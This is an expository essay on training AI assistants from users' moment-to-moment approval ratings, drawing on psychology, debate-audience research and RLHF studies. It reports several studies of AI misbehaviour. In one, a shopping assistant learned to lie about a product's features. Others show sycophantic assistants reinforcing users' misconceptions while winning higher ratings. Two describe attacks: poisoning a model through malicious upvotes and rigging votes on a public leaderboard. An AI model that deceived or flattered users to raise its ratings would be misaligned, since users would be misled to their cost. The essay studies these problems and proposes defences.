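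$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9}\approx 0.69$$

so the assistant should probably still give it. The difficulty is that a developer can't get the 50% and the 90% from dial readings alone. They would have to ask some users what they wanted.

### Approval as a comparison with the usual

MacGlashan and colleagues also treat feedback as a comment, but as a comment on whether an action was better than what the learner normally does. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), assumes that feedback follows the advantage function:

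$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that policy would choose.

Suppose a blunt rent warning is worth 0.2 to users, and a constructive one that suggests a way to cut the rent is worth 0.6. If the assistant gives the constructive version 10% of the time, its average is 0.24, and a constructive warning should get feedback of +0.36, the difference. Once the assistant has improved and gives that version 90% of the time, its average is 0.56, and the same warning should get only +0.04, even though it is as good as before.

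To test whether feedback depends on past behaviour, the researchers showed people a virtual dog that behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the acceptable route. Average feedback on the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to +50, was +9.8 from people who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen acceptable behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

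People clearly judged the same step differently depending on what had come before. But their ratings fit the advantage function only loosely. Under that function, a dog that repeats its usual behaviour should get about zero, and the drop from good to acceptable should get the worst rating. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, praise faded but stayed well above zero. People's feedback is probably a mixture of "that was right" and "that was better than usual".

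Fading praise can train out a good behavior if a developer treats each reward as a direct measure of the behavior's value. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many quick rewards. Later they rewarded it once for staying still, and it began to move. The single reward was smaller than TAMER's prediction, so the method lowered its estimate for staying still until moving forward had the higher estimate. An assistant's reward model could lower its estimate of a helpful habit in the same way if users turned the dial to +0.6 for it in March but only to +0.2 in June, once they were used to it.

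COACH avoids this, because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. However, it needs zero to mean "no better or worse than usual", so a user who rests the dial at +0.3 would reinforce everything the assistant said. Using changes in the reading doesn't fully solve this. The fall of 0.7 at the rent warning measures the warning against the praise before it, while the advantage measures it against other things the assistant could have said at that point.

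### Two experiments with live feedback

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, may have run the closest experiment to training an assistant on a dial. Users played a game in which they collected matching cards with a software partner. They typed instructions, such as where to go and which card to pick up, and could press a positive or negative button at any time while the partner carried out the instructions.

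The researchers treated each button press as if it came 0.2 seconds earlier, added up the presses for each action and kept only the sign, so the reward was either +1 or −1. The agent learned to maximize only the immediate reward. Only 63% of actions received feedback. The researchers raised this to 82% by copying rewards back to earlier actions that had none. About 7% of the rewards were wrong both before and after this change.

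Over 11 rounds of playing and retraining, users played 3,368 games and gave 46,573 instructions. The share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Users had also learned to give better instructions, so the researchers had people play with the first and last agents during the same period without telling them which was which. The first agent carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last 83.6%, so most of the gain came from improvement in the agent.

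In a shorter comparison, ignoring negative feedback slowed learning, with fourth-round accuracy of 76.8% instead of 81.0%. Copying rewards backwards helped early on but made little difference by the end. Simple rewards were good enough here, even with some errors.

Praise didn't fade as the agent improved in this game. The share of actions with positive feedback rose from 45% to 60%, probably because the instruction gave users a fixed standard, so they could judge each move without comparing it with earlier games. Suhr and Artzi measured success by asking other people whether the agent had followed the instruction, rather than treating the rise in positive feedback as proof.

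Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, collected something much more like a dial reading. This is where the ratings that Pref-GUIDE reused come from. The 50 raters moved a mouse pointer over a scale to show how well the agent was doing at bowling, the treasure hunt or hide-and-seek. Based on their own trials, the researchers assumed a fixed delay of two seconds for bowling and one second for the other games. They then added the rating to the game's own reward at every step:

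$$r_t=r_t^{\text{human}}+r_t^{\text{game}}$$

People gave feedback for ten minutes, then a model of their ratings provided it for another ten. In the two harder games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of agents trained on the game's reward alone. The difference in bowling was small.

GUIDE used a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, which gives substantial weight to distant rewards, and its agents apparently didn't get stuck in positive circuits. The game's reward probably helped. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, agents lost a point for every step and gained ten for reaching the target, so an agent that wandered around collecting approval would have kept losing points. A conversation has no such reward unless the developer adds one.

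GUIDE also beat a version of TAMER by a wide margin. The TAMER agents were trained with button presses instead of continuous ratings, but they also learned only from human feedback and didn't look ahead, so the result doesn't show that continuous ratings are better.

Later work has moved away from using the rating directly as a reward. Pref-GUIDE turned GUIDE's ratings into comparisons and mostly got better results. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal in which users' satisfaction would adjust how an agent selects and combines other measures of success, and argues that it won't work. Under that plan, the café user's approval might change how much weight the assistant gives to the user's savings, but pleasing the user would still be the top-level goal.

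### From moves to sentences

Suhr and Artzi's users could judge a move at once, because they had written the instruction and could see the cards. The café user didn't know the answer to their question, but they can still judge some things immediately, such as whether the assistant is answering the question, repeating itself or using terms it hasn't explained. For these, it seems reasonable to treat each reading as a judgement of the latest sentence, as TAMER would. The user can't judge so quickly whether the rent figures belong in the answer.

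An answer also involves many more decisions than a move in a game. The card-collecting agent had five possible actions, while the assistant chooses about 150 words a minute and, in effect, has already chosen the topics, their order and the tone. A dip in approval during the warning could be a reaction to any of these choices, and no formula for converting the trace into a reward can separate their effects.

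Planned comparisons can separate some of them. In the earlier example, the dial fell by 0.8 for a blunt warning and by 0.5 for one that included a way to cut the rent. If the assistant uses each version half the time, the average fall is 0.65, so the blunt version gets a reward of −0.15 and the constructive one +0.15. These rewards are rough estimates of COACH's advantage. They don't encourage the assistant to leave the warning out, because both versions include it. But the developer has to decide beforehand that the answer needs a warning, and the dial then helps only with how to give it.

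The developer should also check what users mean by the dial before choosing a conversion. One way is to ask some users in advance whether they want to hear about risks, then compare their dial readings when the assistant mentions one. If the dial falls just as far for people who said they wanted the warning, the readings mostly reflect how welcome the news is, and the developer shouldn't treat them as instructions about what to say.

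## Does approval in the moment match later judgement and real benefit?

A developer who runs the comparison between two rent warnings will learn which version users dislike less while they hear it. That doesn't settle which version is better advice. There are three different things a developer might want to measure:

- how the user feels during the answer, which a dial records
- the user's verdict once the answer is over, which a thumbs-up or a star rating records
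- whether the answer left the user better off

The café user could turn the dial down at the rent figures, call the answer excellent at 60 seconds, and still lose their savings. A rating given in hindsight comes closer to measuring real benefit, but it is still an opinion.

Debate viewers' average dial readings predicted their later verdicts fairly well. But verdicts often don't match real benefit, and training an assistant on them can widen the gap.

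### How moments add up to a verdict

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues studied how people turn a series of feelings into one judgement. In a 1993 experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

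Kahneman's explanation is the peak-end rule. People's verdict is roughly the average of the most intense moment and the last one:

$$V \approx \frac{x_{\text{peak}}+x_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

How long an experience lasts has little effect on how people later rate it, which psychologists call duration neglect. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman also had people rate pleasant and unpleasant film clips, continuously while watching and then as a whole, and found that making a clip longer had little effect on the overall rating.

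Suppose one answer gets readings of 2, 2, 2, 8, 2 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and another gets a steady 4. The first averages 3 and the second 4, so a developer who trains on averages will favour the second. By the peak-end rule, which averages the highest and last readings, the first scores (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 and the second scores 4, so users looking back would prefer the first. If the second answer were twice as long, with the same steady reading, its peak-end score would stay the same.

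Hans Baumgartner, Mita Sujan and Dan Padgett reported a similar pattern for television advertisements in 1997. Viewers' overall judgements depended heavily on the peak and the end, and viewers liked advertisements that improved as they went along. Longer advertisements did better only if they built towards a high point.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek, Reeshad Dalal and colleagues found that the peak-end score correlated with the verdict at about 0.58, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in verdicts unexplained. Duration had almost no effect, as Kahneman had claimed, but the plain average predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did. Reversals like the one in the example are possible but probably not common, because experiences with high peaks tend to have high averages too.

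The peak-end rule is also ambiguous for an answer that mixes good and bad news. The café trace reaches +0.4 during the praise and ends at +0.2, which gives a score of +0.3. If the user remembers the rent warning most, the peak is −0.3 and the score is −0.05. The rule is more useful for predicting the effect of moving the praise to the end. The advice is the same and the average stays at +0.1, but the peak-end score rises from +0.3 to +0.4.

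We shouldn't conclude that later judgement is a more accurate measure than approval in the moment, because most people in the cold-water experiment chose the more painful option when they relied on their memories.

### Liking a lesson and learning from it

Baggaley once had to stop a television producer who wanted to fire a presenter on the spot because audience readings were low whenever the presenter appeared. Baggaley pointed out that someone who scores badly for visual appeal may still be a good teacher. A programme can also get high readings throughout and still fail to achieve its purpose.

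Baggaley's anti-smoking film looked successful only because the panel's average hid the smokers' disapproval. Some films in the same project left smokers more militant about their right to smoke. The smokers' readings fell when a white coat or a lung X-ray appeared on screen, so a developer who looked at those readings separately could have spotted the problem.

Teaching experiments show a gap between how much students feel they have learned and how much they have actually learned, and looking at subgroups wouldn't fix it. In a study published in 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned university physics students to hear a polished lecture or to work through the same material actively in class. The active group scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. The researchers think the students took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. In a 2013 experiment by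 Shana Carpenter and colleagues, people watched a video of a lecturer speaking either fluently or haltingly. Those who saw the fluent lecturer expected to remember more but did not do significantly better on the test.

In both experiments, people judged their learning after the lesson. The developer of a tutoring assistant would therefore need to test the students, because replacing the dial with a rating at the end wouldn't solve this problem.

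Users may have the same trouble judging an assistant. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which beginners debugged machine-learning programs with a language model's help. Participants did poorly with a highly sycophantic version, which reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much. Most said they hadn't noticed any sycophancy, and users can't lower their dial rating in response to a fault they don't notice.

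### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately is really rating a prediction. The café user can't yet see whether the café will succeed. Their approval depends on what they now expect, and the assistant has just influenced what they expect. In simplified form, the value a person sees in the advice is

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

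where $U(s)$ is how well things go for the user if the world is in state $s$. The immediate value averages over the user's beliefs $b$ about the world, which the assistant can change by talking. The hindsight value averages over $P$, a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

For example, if a successful café counts as +1 and a failed one as −1, a user who knows that their planned café has a 40% chance of success values opening it at −0.2. If the assistant's praise convinces them that the chance is 80%, they value it at +0.6. The assistant's rating goes up, but the café is no more likely to succeed.

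The researchers tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask about it. The researchers then scored the customer's true utility as 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $800 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $600 would score 0.75.

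A larger language model played the customers and supplied the feedback for training. When it gave feedback before learning how the purchase turned out, its satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true utility fell below zero. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When the simulated customer gave feedback only after learning whether the product met the requirement, satisfaction and utility rose together.

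Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants trained in these two ways. Each person rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
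|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost identically. Higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but ratings and utility were not significantly correlated for the one trained on immediate feedback. How well ratings track benefit therefore depends on which assistant people are rating. A developer might find that dial readings closely match outcomes before training, but they would have to check again afterwards, because training could destroy the match.

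The shopping task is unusually easy to judge in hindsight because customers could learn within minutes whether they had got what they needed. They also chose from a few fixed questions and read prewritten replies. The café user might wait a year for an outcome that depends on the location, the economy and the coffee as well as the advice.

Liang and colleagues avoid waiting for real outcomes during training by having a language model simulate them. They argue that this reduces the incentive to mislead even if the assistant's own model of the world produces the simulation, because the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making the user more optimistic. The simulation can still be wrong. If the model underestimates how often cafés fail, ratings based on simulated hindsight will be too high for advice to open one.

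None of the participants used a dial. They gave their immediate ratings at the end of a conversation, after hearing everything the assistant had to say. The café user has less information at second 25, so a dial reading should be at least as vulnerable to this problem.

### What users of Claude rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for three kinds of risk: that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements over to Claude, and that Claude was taking over decisions or actions that should reflect the user's own values. To protect users' privacy, language models classified the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries.

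Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

The evidence about approval comes from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average.

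The results were more mixed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had apparently acted against their own values. In a typical case of acting against their values, a user sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them and they wished they hadn't sent it.

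The ratings probably differ because only the second group knew something had gone wrong. But some of the difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases, because expressions of regret were among the signs they looked for, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. Ratings can apparently reflect harm that users recognize, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy is likely to be grateful for help in uncovering it.

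The study can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings, because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. However, the pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't just a result of people giving higher ratings when they discuss certain subjects, such as their relationships.

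Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it several answers to each of 360 prompts written to elicit these behaviours. Picking the answers it scored highest did not make the behaviours much more or less common. This is better than expected from the thumbs data, but the reward model still did little to prevent the behaviours.

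### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Experiments that randomly assign people to an assistant can show whether agreement itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply. The dilemmas came from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The replies either approved of what the person had done (the sycophantic condition) or disapproved.

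After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. Results from the written dilemmas were similar, with quality ratings up to 15% higher.

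These people may not have been worse off. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, and the study measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. The case for harm is stronger in the written dilemmas because of the forum's judgement. The study also compared the sycophantic assistant only with a disapproving one, so people may have liked it mainly because it didn't criticize them.

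Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by adding a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. They also followed people for longer, with 1,364 participants over three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had none. The conversations were about personal situations in which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

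After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant tended to feel better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and they found the conversation more helpful. Over the three weeks, however, they reported being less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their general emotional well-being was no different.

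This difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, so it needs replication. If it is real, ratings of individual conversations favoured the wrong assistant, the sycophantic one, throughout.

In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking which assistant was most useful would therefore have produced a different result from asking which one people preferred, and an "approval" dial is closer to asking about preference.

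People's willingness to follow advice seems to be a poor measure of how much it helps them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. They also found that following the advice did not improve people's well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the trial had 2,302 participants, and the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, even if the advice is good.

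Developers have a practical reason to keep using immediate ratings. In *Position*, a paper calling for assistants optimized for long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that outcomes such as less regret or progress towards a goal arrive late, are hard to observe and are hard to trace to a particular reply. Immediate ratings are already the easiest signal to collect, and a dial would produce more of them.

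### What the moment shows and hindsight misses

Some momentary reactions are worth measuring for their own sake. If the café user gets confused at second 25 because the assistant hasn't explained what breaking even means, the developer wants to know, whether or not the café succeeds. The same goes for boredom and offence. With a joke or a bedtime story, enjoyment in the moment is most of the benefit.

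People also forget these reactions, which is why radio researchers recorded them during the broadcast. A user who was lost at second 25 but caught up by second 40 may call the whole answer clear, and the developer wouldn't know which sentence to fix. A dial could identify the sentence, but a dial labelled "approval" can't distinguish confusion from dislike of the news. A separate "I'm lost" button might distinguish them if people used it consistently, but the early classroom trials of the Program Analyzer give some reason to doubt that they would.

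Judgements made in hindsight are biased by more than peaks and endings. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge the same decision more favourably when it turns out well. Suppose the assistant correctly tells 100 users that their cafés each have a 40% chance of success, and all of them go ahead. About 40 will succeed, and many of those owners may decide that the assistant was too pessimistic, although it gave everyone the same accurate estimate.

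A developer can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over many users, but this doesn't help with users who take the warning seriously and keep their jobs. They never find out what would have happened to the café, so they have no outcome to rate. The same is true in Liang and colleagues' study with people, where customers who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. Much of a good warning's value comes from the losses it prevents. To measure that value, the developer would have to randomly assign users a more or less prominent warning and compare how much money each group has a year later.

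## Whose readings are collected, and can they be manipulated?

A developer can learn only from users who turn the dial, and they may differ from those who don't. Their readings may also depend on how other people seem to be reacting. Some users may turn the dial to change what the assistant does, regardless of what they think of the answer. Broadcasters who show dial readings on screen during election debates have faced all of these problems.

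### Small panels and self-selected ones

In 2008 CNN showed about 9.2 million viewers the live reactions of 25 undecided voters in Columbus, Ohio, according to SMU's *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*. Mitchell notes that CNN had 39 for a 2012 debate. *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* (Davis, Bowers and Memon, 2011) reports that the BBC used 12 undecided voters per candidate for the 2010 British debates.

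If individual readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the café user's dial, the standard error of the average is 0.14 for 12 people and 0.08 for 39. An assistant with thousands of users would have much less random error, but even a large group can be unrepresentative. For an Australian debate in 2007, Channel Nine used a panel of "average" Sydney voters. The news site Crikey objected that they weren't representative and that nobody knew how they had been planning to vote.

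Two polls on a New Zealand debate in 2011 show how much it matters who takes part. In *Alex Tarrant live-blogs from the TVNZ election debate*, Tarrant (2011) reported that viewers who chose to text the broadcaster TVNZ put the prime minister, John Key, ahead of the Labour leader, Phil Goff, by 61% to 39%. In Horizon Research's *RadioLIVE-HorizonPoll*, a survey of 534 people who had watched, weighted to match the population and its votes at the previous election, Goff won by 41% to 33.6%. This gap could have arisen without any organized texting if Key's supporters were keener to text.

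### What silence teaches a reward model

Feedback on an assistant is more like the text poll. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users left on about 0.1% of messages. Hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional chats and help with personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The researchers labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a missing heart counted as a negative rating.

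Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a short formula:

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to react, and $Y$ is 1 if a reaction appears. The developer sees only $Y$. Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a chatty one, but half of those who like the factual answer react to it, while only 5% of those who like the chatty answer do. The reaction rates are 40% and 4%, so a reward model that treats no reaction as dislike will rate the factual answer ten times as highly.

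If a share $p$ of users like an answer and a share $t$ of those react, the share of silent users who liked it is

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid Y=0)=\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

That comes to 67% for the factual answer and 79% for the chatty one. Most of the "dislikes" in the training data would come from satisfied people.

Differences between topics do limited harm, because training mostly compares answers to the same question. The harm is greater when one answer to a question is more likely to draw a reaction than another. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate reward for safety. The rent warning could be underrated in the same way if users who find it valuable are too busy thinking about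 their savings to touch the dial.

Wang and colleagues address this by training one model to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict whether they react. Together, the models estimate how many silent users were satisfied. In tests with simulated silence, this produced accurate reward models. However, the proof that the method is unbiased assumes that these estimates are right, and the data alone can't guarantee that. For example, a 4% reaction rate could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 5% of those react, or that 5% like it and 80% of those react.

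### Estimating what silent users think

A dial also records disapproval, though this is of limited help. If the developer treats untouched dials as missing data, they avoid mistaking silence for indifference, but the remaining readings come from people who felt strongly enough to move the dial.

Suppose 1,000 users hear the rent warning. Forty turn the dial up, 60 turn it down and 900 leave it alone. At least two very different situations would produce these numbers:

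| | Satisfied users | Share of them who react | Dissatisfied users | Share of them who react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users are satisfied | 800 | 5% | 200 | 30% |
| Most users are dissatisfied | 400 | 10% | 600 | 10% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested several corrections for this in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to react to an unsatisfactory answer. By that measure, 62% of the answers were satisfactory, but only 26% of the simulated feedback was positive. Giving each topic its proper weight raised the estimate to only 36% to 38%, because dissatisfied users were still overrepresented within each topic.

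To get closer, the researchers assumed that satisfied users typically react about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to react. This gave an estimate of 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. When they repeated the simulation 50 times, the range always included the true figure, while the range from a model without these assumptions never did.

But the assumptions suited the simulation, where satisfied users' response rates also averaged 7%. When Morandi and Viswanathan made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points and the uncorrected average by only 2.5. They write that a company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback, but I doubt this works for the second assumption. A company that sees 40 turns up and 60 turns down can't tell whether dissatisfied users react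 six times as often as satisfied ones or equally often unless it asks some of the silent users.

### Fake graphs that changed viewers' minds

Broadcasters call the moving line that shows a panel's average "the worm". Davis and colleagues tested whether it influences people watching at home. They had 150 students watch the last British leaders' debate of 2010 live in two lecture theatres. The worm on screen supposedly showed undecided voters' reactions, but one of the researchers was steering it from his office. In one room, software made the line rise more steeply and fall more gently whenever Gordon Brown spoke, and in the other it did the same for Nick Clegg.

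| Who won the debate? | Worm favoured Brown | Worm favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| David Cameron | 13% | 4% |

Only 13% of the students said they were sure the worm had been manipulated, and it influenced even those who said they disagreed with it. The worm also affected whom students wanted as prime minister. Davis and colleagues write that it changed voting intentions too, but the evidence is weaker because they asked how much the debate would influence each student's vote, which isn't the same as the worm's influence. They also had to tell everyone the truth straight afterwards, so the study can't show how long the effect would have lasted.

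*Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) had earlier found a large effect. Participants watched parts of a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale with a fake graph on the screen. Mitchell reports that people who saw a graph favouring Reagan rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, while those who saw one favouring Mondale rated it more than 20 points below. The total swing was about 36 points.

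Davis and colleagues point out that these participants were turning dials themselves, which may have led them to compare their own readings with the line. The result is therefore less typical of television viewers but more relevant to an assistant, whose users would also be giving ratings.

Other experiments suggest limits to the effect. James Weaver and colleagues put fake graphs on clips from a German talent show in 2009. A negative graph lowered people's ratings, but a positive one had no more effect than a neutral one. In a 2010 dissertation, Barbara Wolf showed 100 Germans a recorded Austrian debate and found that the graph changed their impression of public opinion more than their own judgement of the candidates.

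Dan Schill and Rita Kirk, who helped persuade CNN to use the graphs, object that many of these participants were students. They argue that students have too little interest in a debate to think about it, so they rely on the graph. Mitchell replies that Schill and Kirk offer no evidence for this and cite student studies themselves when they defend the dials' reliability. Mitchell adds that Wolf recruited from the general population, as did Davis and colleagues. Davis and colleagues actually used students, but those students were watching a live debate before an election in which they could vote, which at least answers the objection about interest.

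### How other people's reactions could reach an assistant's user

The café user normally listens alone and sees nobody else's dial. The problem would arise if the developer showed users an average, such as "92% of listeners liked this answer", or if several people used the assistant together and could see each other's readings.

Shared influence also makes a large number of ratings less informative. If the errors in any two users' readings have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ readings is only as precise as the average of

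$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 users and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. Adding another million users would hardly help.

Even without a graph, an assistant can suggest how other people react. It might introduce the weekend stall with "Most people find this part reassuring", and the user might turn the dial up partly because of that remark. The experiments with graphs don't show how strong this effect would be, but training could encourage such remarks if they raised the readings.

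### Disputes over the worm

Political parties have fought over the worm. In 2007 Channel Nine lost its video feed 25 minutes into a debate between John Howard, the Australian prime minister, and Kevin Rudd, the opposition leader. *Who Killed Channel Nine's Feed?* (Knox, 2007) reports that the channel, which had been showing the worm, blamed Howard's Liberal Party for the cut. The vice-president of the National Press Club, which hosted the debate, said Nine had broken an agreement with the parties. Howard denied any involvement (BBC News, *Australian row over TV 'worm'*, 2007).

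In 2011, the New Zealand blogger David Farrar identified three suspected Labour supporters on a panel of 65 supposedly undecided voters, according to the blog post *new zealand are worms flawed* (2011). Michele Levine, who ran the polling firm behind the worm, acknowledged that at least one was a Labour supporter. But she told the NZ Herald that three people couldn't distort the result and that no panel member had consistently given overwhelming support to one side.

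The arithmetic mostly supports her. If $k$ people in a panel of $n$ report $v$ instead of their honest reading $h$, the average moves by

$$\frac{k\,(v-h)}{n}$$

If three people in a group of 65 report +1 instead of 0, the average rises by about 0.05, while two people doing so in a panel of 12 raise it by 0.17. Jeff Bowers, one of Davis's co-authors, was referring to such small panels when he warned in the University of Bristol's *Voters swayed by interactive 'worm' graph during election debate* that one or two people could influence the worm.

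Levine's check would catch only crude manipulation. Someone who adds 0.2 to every reading is much harder to spot, although three such people would move the average of 65 people by less than 0.01. A sincere supporter can also produce the same readings as someone trying to rig the result, so a developer who removes every one-sided rater will lose honest opinions.

### Changing an assistant with ordinary ratings

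The average reading matters less to someone who wants to change what an assistant says about only one subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a single user could make such a change with only the prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons available to everyone. The researchers simulated that user's feedback, mixed it with ordinary ratings and trained two small language models on the combined data.

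A few hundred malicious ratings were enough to teach the models to repeat false facts, spread invented financial news or write insecure code, depending on the experiment. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably have missed the problem.

In one set of experiments, malicious ratings made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, a much larger share than one person could supply to a popular assistant. But a smaller share may still be enough to affect training. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence from other poisoning research that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data.

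Public rankings of AI models face a similar threat. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulated attacks and several defences against them. Votes that looked normal were the hardest to detect. Detecting repetitive votes removed 80% of the gain from one attack, but another attack still raised a model by more than six places despite a different filter.

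### Defences

The developer can reduce self-selection by inviting a random sample of users to rate. A dial works better here than a thumbs-up button because users have to be invited before they see the answer, so whether they accept can't depend on how good it is. If the developer then randomly assigns the users who accept to see either a blunt or a constructive rent warning, the comparison between the two groups is fair, as long as both groups abandon the dial at the same rate.

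The people who accept may still differ from those who decline. Suppose 60% of invited users take part and 70% of them are satisfied. Overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 42%, if everyone who declined would have been dissatisfied, to 82%, if they would all have been satisfied. If only 10% take part and 70% of them are satisfied, the range is 7% to 97%. Using a dial takes more attention than pressing a button, so the developer might have to pay people to get a useful response rate.

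Random invitations also make manipulation harder. If the developer collects ratings in 1% of conversations, someone who needs 200 ratings would have to hold about 20,000 conversations. This protection disappears if users can also submit ratings without being invited.

A developer can easily remove the influence of a displayed average by hiding other people's readings until a user has finished rating. Davis and colleagues recommend something similar to broadcasters. The assistant could still hint at how others react, so the developer would also need to check its answers for such hints.

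Limits on each account matter more for a dial than for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because ten minutes of listening produces 600 readings. If each reading counts separately, a person who talks to the assistant all day will have far more influence than an occasional user. The developer can avoid this by averaging each account's readings before combining accounts, and by limiting how many conversations from one account enter the training data. Neither measure helps much against someone with hundreds of accounts.

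A median is harder to move than a mean. Suppose five users' honest readings of the rent warning are −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The mean is −0.26 and the median is −0.3. If the last user reports +1 instead, the mean rises to −0.04 but the median stays at −0.3.

An assistant's users rarely rate the same answer, so a developer can't take the median of their readings directly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that estimates a separate set of reward parameters for each rater and then takes the median of each parameter. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain only a little by misreporting their preferences. But it needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, and most users may never provide that many.

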